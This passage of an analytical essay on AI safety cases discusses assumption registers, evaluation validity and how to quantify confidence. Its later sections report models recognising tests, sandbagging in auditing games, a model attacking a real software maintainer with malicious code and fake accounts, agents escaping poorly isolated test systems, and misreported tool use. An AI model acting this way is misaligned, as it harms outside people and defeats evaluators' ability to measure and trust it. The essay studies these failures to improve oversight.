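SCSC's extensions loosen these limits. A writer can attach a confidence argument to the link between a claim and an assumption, and that argument can include a derivation or a summary of past results. A reviewer can also challenge an assumption with counter-evidence and mark it as defeated. This records a failure, but a reader cannot tell how many tests, if any, an undefeated assumption has survived.

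Assurance 2.0 does have a threshold, but it serves another purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a reviewer might accept a claim *c* on the basis of evidence *e* when

P(c | e) > t

where P(c | e) is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the claim is true given the evidence, and *t* is the chosen threshold. They usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers. In both forms, the threshold concerns whether today's evidence is good enough. An In²Test threshold is part of a prediction that later results can contradict.

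However, an In²Test record doesn't show which conclusions depend on an assumption, as a GSN diagram does, and it has no place for specific doubts, which Assurance 2.0 records as defeaters. It therefore makes sense to keep the diagram and list the details of each assumption in an assumption register. The register can use the identifiers that GSN already gives every element.

### One register entry in full

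The entry below is an invented example. It concerns the assumption that a model which fails the capture-the-flag exercises lacks the dangerous capability. In the example, cybersecurity apprentices who could search the internet solved an average of 12 of the 40 exercises, and the model solved three.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A7 |
| Assumption | A model that solves 6 or fewer of the 40 exercises cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level in an attack on a power company |
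| Place in the argument | Joins "the model solved 3 of the 40 exercises" to "the model lacks the capability" |
| Derivation | Analytical: like the exercises, a real attack requires finding and exploiting weaknesses |
| Context factors | A web browser but no specialised hacking tools; no further training; two hours per exercise |
| Check | Non-experts using the model attack a replica of a power company's network, and apprentices attack it with only an internet search |
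| Threshold | The assumption fails if the non-experts complete at least 80% as many stages of the attack as the apprentices |
| Action if it fails | Withdraw the claim of inability and restrict the model until a new safety case is ready |
| Record so far | Held for two earlier models; failed for none; one result not counted because that model had extra tools |
| What falls if it is false | The inability claim for this model, the approval to deploy it without extra safeguards, and the safety case for a smaller model that relies on the same exercises |
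| Accepted by | The head of cyber risk, 12 October 2026 |

The limit of six, half the apprentices' average, is as arbitrary as In²Test's 80%, but it gives "fails these tasks" a definite meaning. If the next model solves seven exercises, the developer can no longer use this assumption, however small the increase seems.

The entry shows that the derivation is weak. Even if the exercises and a real attack require some of the same skills, a model could fail the exercises for reasons that wouldn't matter in an attack. For instance, it might stop too early, while a person working with it would keep going. Having non-experts use the model in the check is one way to test for this.

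Unlike In²Test's significance count, the record can include failures and excluded results. The developer wrote down the context factors in advance, so it had a reason to exclude the model with extra tools.

Two successes are weak evidence. If three in ten models with such low scores could give a non-expert this much help, and the check always detected it, the assumption would still hold for two randomly chosen models 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

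Using the replica as a check also assumes that it resembles a power company's real network. The developer should record this assumption and the assumption that the model did not underperform on purpose in separate entries. If one entry combined them, the developer would not know after a failure which assumption was false, like the company in the GQM+Strategies example whose profits fell short.

The head of cyber risk has accepted the use of the assumption in the argument, not the residual risk.

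A register like this would be familiar to safety engineers, who already keep hazard logs. Feakins and colleagues describe these logs as tools for tracking the hazards that an organisation has to reduce. A hazard log can link to a system that assigns the necessary work, and an assumption register could use the same system to assign the checks.

### Comparison with audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations. The format covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the process was protected from conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should report their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

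Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. Eighteen discussed limitations, but only 12 addressed assumptions, and none of those 12 received full marks for it. Of the 25 research papers they surveyed, 23 made assumptions a central part of their advice on reporting, although this category is broad enough to include considering the context in which people will use a system. Evaluators seem to neglect assumptions despite plenty of advice to report them.

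An audit card would contain much of the register entry. Its checklist covers which tools the model had, why the chosen method measures the capability in question, and how to interpret the scores. It also covers what changes would make the evaluation obsolete, which none of the 20 reports explicitly stated.

The audit card is better than the register entry at showing how far to trust the people who did the work. The entry doesn't record whether the developer's own staff ran the check on the replica network, or whether they had a reason to want it to succeed. The entry should link to an audit card for each check.

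But an assumption may last through many audits, and each audit card describes only one. The three results in the illustrative record would be on three cards, which a reader would have to collect to learn how often the assumption had held. The card format also doesn't require auditors to state in advance which result would prove an assumption false, or to list the decisions that would then need revisiting. *Defeater Cards*, a 2026 paper on characterizing and managing defeaters in safety cases, comes closer to the register's purpose because it starts from doubts about the argument.

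Government guidance is less explicit about assumptions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to report at least the evaluation's purpose, the method, the system's settings, the limits on interpreting the results and any conflicts of interest. The list has no separate item for assumptions. An evaluator could include them under the method, where ISED asks evaluators to explain why the chosen measures suit their purpose, but could also follow the list without naming any.

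Publishing a register can help attackers if it includes details of dangerous tests. To address this, ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. For entry A7, the public version could leave out the exercises and the design of the replica network but keep the assumption, its record and what depends on it. Outsiders could then see how much of the safety case depends on two successful checks.

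## Testing whether evaluation results carry over to deployment

Entry A7 covers the assumption that results from forty exercises carry over to a real attack. The developer also has to assume that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the test setting resembles the deployment. Researchers tested all four kinds of assumption in 2025 and 2026, mostly in areas where a wrong answer does less damage than in a safety case.

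### A proxy that was off by 61 points

Medicine is a good field for checking a proxy because researchers can safely observe the real outcome. Bean and colleagues asked language models to name the condition in medical cases written by doctors. They also ran a randomised trial in which people talked to the models and then gave their own answers. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the results. The models were right 95% of the time on their own, but people using them were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

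Raman and colleagues split the 61-point gap by changing one feature of the test at a time:

| Who answers, and from what | Correct condition | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a doctor's complete description | 95% | |
| The model, from a user's own description | 83% | 12 points |
| The model, in a back-and-forth conversation with the user | 64% | 19 points |
| The user, after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

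They blame unstated assumptions, not the quality of the benchmark. The drops of 12 and 19 points come from task assumptions, which concern whether the test conversations resemble real ones. Researchers can check these assumptions by comparing the test conversations with a sample of real ones.

The other 30 points come from an outcome assumption, that a right answer from the model leads to a right decision by the user. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, gives the example of a patient who dismisses a correct diagnosis of appendicitis. A better benchmark would not reveal this problem, because the problem depends on what people do after the model answers.

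The distinction is useful, but the 30 points are what remained after the other two steps, so they include the effect of any other difference between the benchmark and the trial. The size of the gap also depended on the question. When the question was what the patient should do, such as stay at home or go to hospital, accuracy fell only from 56% to 44%. A developer therefore can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every later score.

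For an inability argument, this gap was harmless, since people got less from the models than the test suggested. The dangerous case would be a model that does badly alone but well with a person who supplies what it lacks. The trial shows that a model's score can be a poor guide to what people achieve with the model, but not that the dangerous case occurs.

Expert opinion can be a poor proxy too. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers preferred notes written with a model's help and reconsidered which tests to order, but got no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. Developers who ask security experts whether an exercise resembles a real attack also assume that a favourable opinion means a good result.

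A developer could check its cyber exercises in stages, using several older public models. It would run the exercises first with its own prompts, then with prompts written by non-experts, and finally have non-experts work with each model on the replica network. The exercises would fail as a proxy if one model gave non-experts more help than another model that had solved at least five more exercises. Raman and colleagues also recommend testing task assumptions before outcome assumptions. This order makes sense because a few hundred conversations cost much less than a trial.

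### What a score takes for granted

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that a score is never a direct measurement of capability. To treat it as one, an evaluator needs a theory of how capability produces answers. Most evaluators use the simplest theory without saying so:

observed score = true ability + random error

Under this theory, every question counts equally, and averaging over many questions cancels the error. Psychologists who design tests for people have other theories. In item response theory, a right answer to a hard question is evidence of more ability than a right answer to an easy one. In a cognitive diagnostic model, each question requires certain skills, and in one version a test-taker needs all of them to answer correctly.

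Jo and Wilson scored seven open models on eight tasks under four theories. Simple averages and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order, but the choice of theory changed what the scores meant. For example, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them because its questions were easier.

The choice could matter more for a safety case. Entry A7's limit of six solved exercises gives every exercise equal weight. Suppose each exercise requires a model to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and then move through the network. A model that can do only the first two steps would solve no exercises, the same result as a model that can do none of them. But the more able model could greatly help someone who already has software for moving through networks.

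To guard against this, the developer could also score each exercise by stage. The assumption might fail if the model completes any one type of stage in more than half of the exercises, even if it solves few exercises from start to finish. Jo and Wilson likewise recommend trying other plausible theories and explaining any differences in the results.

A developer who makes an inability argument usually has no real-world outcomes to compare with test scores, so the argument depends more heavily on the theory behind the test. When outcomes are available, one could argue that a test needs no theory if its scores predict them. Jo and Wilson accept that real-world outcomes are the final standard for judging a test.

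### Whether the evaluators tried hard enough

The claim that evaluators drew out a model's full ability is false if somebody else gets better performance from the same model. Others can easily do so when the evaluators limit how much computation the model can use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising this limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

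Jo and Wilson point out that a model's score shifts systematically with the wording of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. If evaluators run the same prompt a hundred times, they average out the random error but not these effects.

A prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. An earlier team had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead wrote or collected 20 questions and chose the best set of up to five for each model, using some of the transcripts to make the choice and the rest to check it.

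AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using the same questions for every model lowered the score by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 scored about the same with or without shared questions, and nobody could have known in advance which models' scores would drop. A developer who reuses last year's prompts on a new model risks the same drop, and the low score would look just like a real inability to tell tests from real use.

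To check the assumption, the developer could give the model to a second team that has several times the first team's computing budget and has not seen its prompts. In the running example, the assumption would fail if the second team got the model to solve more than six exercises, up from three. If the model solved five, the assumption would not fail, but the result would suggest that the first team had stopped too early.

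This is a stronger check than Goemans and colleagues' recommendation to continue until scores level off. Scores might level off only because one team has run out of ideas.

Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An inflated score is a conservative error in an inability argument because it overstates what the model can do, but it would invalidate any check of whether the exercises predict real performance.

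### Whether a model behaves the same way in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Current models are fairly good at this. Li and colleagues found AUROC scores from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models and 746 transcripts, and the newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in the study internally represent test prompts and deployment prompts differently.

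Many of the tests developers use are even easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

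A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. In 1% to 27% of runs of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour rather than ability, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Both findings may be right, since a model could give the same answers in a test but act more carefully.

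Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during deployment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. A register entry could count the assumption as failed if the rate is more than twice as high in evaluations as in deployment. But Beam's developers concede that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that this happens often.

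If a model fails the check, the evaluators may have to withhold a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

### An attack on a real target

In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise. The model could use the open internet and some safety filters were off, conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes to the code.

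AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

The model had described the people it attacked as simulated, which might lead us to assume that it would stop if it knew a target was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the task, indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet, so that nothing it did could reach the outside world.

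The attack rate did not fall, and the model continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's answers to direct questions did change, and after about four additions it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. Asking a model whether an action would be wrong is therefore a bad way to check whether it will take that action.

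The comforting assumption clearly failed for Mythos 5. However, the follow-up experiment was a simulation, and the model might have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often. But the original attack had a real target, which makes the result for Mythos 5 harder to dismiss.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for later Anthropic models, at 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these later models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

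Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or awareness explains the improvement.

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack either, but this is less reassuring than it looks because its reasoning for holding back mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome those obstacles. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, at 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. These results are consistent with that concern but don't prove it, because GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results.

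Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model says the setting is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less credit when the model suspects an alignment test. A register could include a rule that an attack counts as a failure whatever the model says about the setting, and a rule that a run without an attack counts as a success only if the model shows no suspicion, either in its reasoning or when asked afterwards.

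When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the exercises, it identified them as an alignment test 45% of the time. So evaluators would have to set aside many of its good runs, and probably more of those from newer Anthropic models.

### Test systems that were not sealed off

The July incident also exposed assumptions about the test setting. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had configured the tasks incorrectly and left them without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). It said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI had wrongly assumed that the training would hold up in a new setting.

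In other cases, evaluators thought the test system had no connection to the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. METR investigated another failure of isolation, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

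Isolation is much easier to check than most assumptions in a safety case. Before each run, evaluators can try to reach an outside address from the test system, and one successful connection proves the assumption false. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a capable model may find a route the evaluators missed, so they should also monitor connections during the run.

Finding out afterwards takes far more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had missed, from runs that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

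### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A test setting should also resemble ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tried to achieve this with real conversations between users and an existing OpenAI model. They removed the model's last reply and had a new, unreleased model write another. An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they ran the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

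This closely resembles the In²Test practice, because the developer writes down a prediction that could prove wrong and then records whether it did. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

The forecasts were good, with some large exceptions. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty.

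For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate in 8.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If a register entry allowed errors of up to a factor of five, the assumption would have failed for this behaviour.

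Errors like this one could have come from wrongly assuming that conversations with the old model resemble those with the new one, or that the simulated environment works like the real product. To find out which assumption was responsible, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. This removed the first possible cause, but the largest errors remained, so they came mostly from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Company ABC, in the GQM+Strategies example, had no such comparison to show which of its assumptions was false.

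The approach also makes tests harder to recognise, because the model sees a real user's words. In these tests, GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Agents are harder to simulate because they may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original code, records of past tool use and other help, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

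Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this test with public chats. The average error was 2.44-fold using a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's recent private data. An auditor could use this version to check a developer's forecasts, at least for ordinary chat.

### The missing answer key

OpenAI could score its forecasts because the misbehaviour was common enough to count and a grader could identify it in the transcripts. Similarly, In²Test's calibration revealed what each rule would have missed because testers covered all the code. With a hidden capability, evaluators have no known answer to check against. If a model fails every exercise, the result is the same whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluators failed to draw it out.

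One clear success by the model would refute a claim that it lacks an ability, but no number of failures would confirm the claim. If entry A7 in the assumption record has held for two earlier models, they may have lacked the ability, or the exercises and the trial on the replica network may have failed to bring it out. A software team that tests every class has less of this problem, because code doesn't change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

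Deployment provides only some of the missing evidence. Users may discover an ability that the evaluators overlooked, but an attacker who discovers one has good reason not to report it. An absence of reports may also mean that nobody tried to elicit the ability.

Rare failures are hard to find even when they are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The developer would need to simulate about 30 million to have a 95% chance. Researchers can improve these odds by sampling more of the conversations where failure seems likely, but only if they can identify those conversations.

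### Planting a hidden ability

Researchers can test evaluators by training a model to hide something and then checking whether the evaluators find it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the model to behave differently, they knew what a successful adjustment should reveal.

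In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team of three or four people trained models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify those models without knowing how the red team had trained them. AISI says the contest evaluated ten detection methods.

To win outright under thresholds set in advance, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, and no more than 50% confident of this for any honest model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. These rules penalise both missed cases and false alarms, much as recall and precision do for a selection rule.

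The blue team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones. This is a serious problem for a safety case that assumes evaluators would notice sandbagging. But the red team was trying to defeat the blue team, so its models may have been harder to catch than a model that nobody designed to deceive.

Planted abilities can also be too easy to find. The red team hides the ability through a particular kind of training, which may leave traces that a detection method learns to spot. An ability that a model learned to hide during ordinary training might leave different traces, or none that the method can recognise.

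Suppose that 10 of 100 models naturally hide a dangerous ability, and that a detection method never flags an honest model and catches 90% of hidden abilities that testers planted in other models. If it also catches 90% of the naturally hidden abilities, 1 of the 91 models that pass (about 1%) will be hiding one. If it catches only 30% of them, 7 of the 97 that pass (about 7%) will be. The results on planted models would be the same in both cases.

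Like the two successes in entry A7, a perfect record in a small study is weak evidence. A method that catches 74% of planted models would still catch all ten models in a ten-model study about 5% of the time.

When evaluators search a model for an ability that a few colleagues have hidden in it, failure is therefore more informative than success. If they can't find the ability, they have little reason to trust the same methods on one whose origin nobody knows. If they find it, they have an evaluated assumption in the In²Test sense, which holds for models of that kind with abilities hidden in that way.

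The developer should record, as a separate assumption, that a naturally hidden ability is no harder to find than one hidden by training. It can assume less by training a copy of the model under assessment to underperform on a harmless task. The two models would then have the same size and design and differ mainly in how the ability came to be hidden.

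## Judging how much confidence a set of assumptions can carry

A developer who records every assumption separately soon has a long register, and an inability argument usually needs all of them to be true. Each may seem likely on its own, but whoever approves the model needs to know how likely they are to all be true.

### Ten assumptions at 95%

Suppose an argument needs ten assumptions and the developer is 95% sure of each. If they are independent, so that learning about one says nothing about the others, the chances multiply:

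0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

There is then a 40% chance that at least one assumption is false.

Without independence, the developer can only work out limits. The worst case is that no two assumptions ever fail together, so the ten 5% chances of failure add up to 50%. The best case is that all ten fail together or not at all, which leaves a single 5% chance. Therefore:

1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 ≤ P(all ten hold) ≤ 0.95

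Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds. The same ten judgements are compatible with anything from a coin toss to 95% confidence.

Barrett and colleagues (2025) did this arithmetic in reverse, starting from the confidence wanted in the conclusion. Their argument about taking a model offline within seven days of a novel cyber attack has seven parts that need a probability. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, whether or not the parts are independent. They expect this to be extremely difficult for any of the seven, and the argument is only a fragment of a full safety case.

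Under this arithmetic, a developer who openly lists twenty assumptions gets a lower figure than one who lists only ten of them, even if both arguments depend on all twenty. Leaving an assumption out amounts to being 100% sure of it, so a high figure from a short list deserves suspicion.

### When assumptions fail together

Treating the assumptions in an AI safety case as independent is a poor default, because one cause can make several of them false. For example, a model that recognises tests might hide its full ability and behave better than it does in use, and the exercises might then be a poor guide to a real attack.

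Suppose there is a 4% chance that the model recognises tests, in which case all ten assumptions are false. Otherwise each has about a 1% chance of being false, independently of the rest. Each is still 95% likely to hold, but there is now about an 86% chance that all ten hold and a 4% chance that all ten are false. If the assumptions were independent, those chances would be about 60% and one in ten trillion.

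When assumptions can fail from a shared cause, their failures overlap. This makes an argument that needs every assumption more likely to hold than if the assumptions were independent, but it weakens an argument that relies on backups. For example, a developer might have two separate reasons to think a model is harmless, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the reasons fail independently, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If the same trick defeats both, the figure could be as high as 10%.

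Software engineers have tested this kind of backup by having separate teams write versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for every team. Two evaluation teams could likewise miss the same hidden ability.

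A cautious developer would therefore use the lower bound when the argument needs every assumption to hold, and would place no more confidence in a set of backups than in the best one. Recording the shared cause as a separate assumption, such as "the model does not recognise these tests", also helps. The developer can then judge the other assumptions on the condition that this one holds, which makes their independence more plausible.

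### What a clean record proves

The 95% figures have to come from somewhere, and a register offers a record of past checks. Suppose an assumption fails at an unknown rate p, and the checks are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, such a bound means that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would have been at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be lower.

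According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the success rate and sees n successes in n trials should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The table shows the corresponding chance of failure.

| Successes, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of failure next time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 25% |
| 4 | 53% | 17% |
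| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |

Entry A7, which has held for two earlier models, belongs in the top row. An In²Test rule with a significance count of 4 belongs in the next row if it has never failed. An assumption with four straight successes could still be false about half the time.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the trials are independent. Testing two models from the same family, trained on similar data, may provide little more evidence than testing one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops conservative calculations for an assessor who doubts that successive tests are independent.

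A clean record is even weaker evidence if someone picked the rule because of its record. If 100 worthless rules each have an even chance of passing any run, about six will, on average, pass all of the first four runs (100 ÷ 2⁴ = 6.25). If the rules are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 99.8%.

A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of rules tried, m:

p = 1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n)

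If a rule is the best of 100 tried and has four successes, the upper bound rises from 53% to 85%. For the best of the 118 rules scored over two runs in the JSeq study, it is 98%. The correction works even if the rules overlap, but it requires a complete count of the rules tried. If a developer tests dozens of thresholds on old models and records only the best one, that count is lost and the correction can't be made.

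### Claims about rare catastrophes

Testing cannot come close to demonstrating the failure rates that matter most. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective that limits the yearly chance of a catastrophe to one in ten million. To show by testing that a system meets that limit, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same impasse with aircraft software, which had a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior beliefs who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

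t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

On test evidence alone, a system that has survived a given number of hours has an even chance of surviving the same number again, so an even chance of surviving a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing. After 1,000 hours, the chance of surviving a million more is about 0.1%. Much greater confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

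Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and find their message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test software and the method of judging results could be trusted. A developer who can simulate millions of conversations overnight faces the same doubts.

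Doubt about the argument itself can easily outweigh the risk it estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two as follows:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of one in ten million, is 95% confident in the argument, and puts the risk at one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is about one in 20,000, or 500 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt, so lowering R₁ further would barely reduce the total. The developer would need 99.99% confidence in the argument to reduce the doubt's contribution to one in ten million.

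Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that less depends on the software. They cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For an AI developer, this is a reason not to rest a claim about catastrophe on an inability argument alone.

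### Putting a probability on each claim

Many researchers want assessors to give each claim a probability and calculate the confidence in the conclusion. The result depends heavily on how the claims support that conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with three claims given probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about dependence | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
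| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
| All remove the same doubts | Highest single value | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The 76% figure also depends on two estimates, that the 85% claim becomes 89% likely if the first claim holds and that the 80% claim becomes 95% likely if both of those claims hold.

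Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts for general use, because both methods produce very low confidence figures near the top of a large argument. Their alternatives suit claims that reinforce each other or cover different situations, but not a list of assumptions that must all be true. Averaging, for example, gives 95% for ten assumptions at 95% each, and would give the same for a hundred. For such a list, the low figures produced by multiplying confidences or adding up doubts are a fair warning.

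In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) doubt that any of these calculations deserves trust. They examined twelve techniques and found that most proposers offered only an example with a plausible answer. Small changes to the examples often produced absurd answers. With one technique, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

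Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach that point, because they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound, and a reviewer would reject a claim held with 0.01% confidence. These checks deal with the absurd cases, but they don't show that conclusions given 76% confidence turn out true about three times in four. Showing that would require the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway ask for.

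Barrett and colleagues propose having language models act as a panel of experts and supply the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

Some practitioners refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think doing so invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that it is useful to calculate how little confidence the evidence supports. This is the best reason to use probabilities, since they are more trustworthy when they show that a safety argument is weak than when they show that it is strong.

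### Leaving no credible doubt

Assurance 2.0 treats probability as secondary to the goal of leaving no credible doubt, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call "indefeasible" confidence in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. The developer must respond to each defeater, or reason for doubt, by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, or showing that the remaining risk is negligible. Until then, the affected claim and every claim above it in the argument count as unsupported.

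This prevents a developer from averaging away a serious problem. But it is hard to say which doubts are credible when the technology changes every few months. Barrett and colleagues had this difficulty with novel cyber attacks. Someone must assess the risk that monitoring will miss one, which is difficult because nobody knows what the attacks would look like.

Defenders of the standard can point out that it doesn't demand certainty. Bloomfield and Rushby allow minor doubts to remain if their combined risk stays below a threshold. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable, but a hundred might not be. And if a developer can't assess a doubt about novel attacks, an "unsupported" verdict seems correct.

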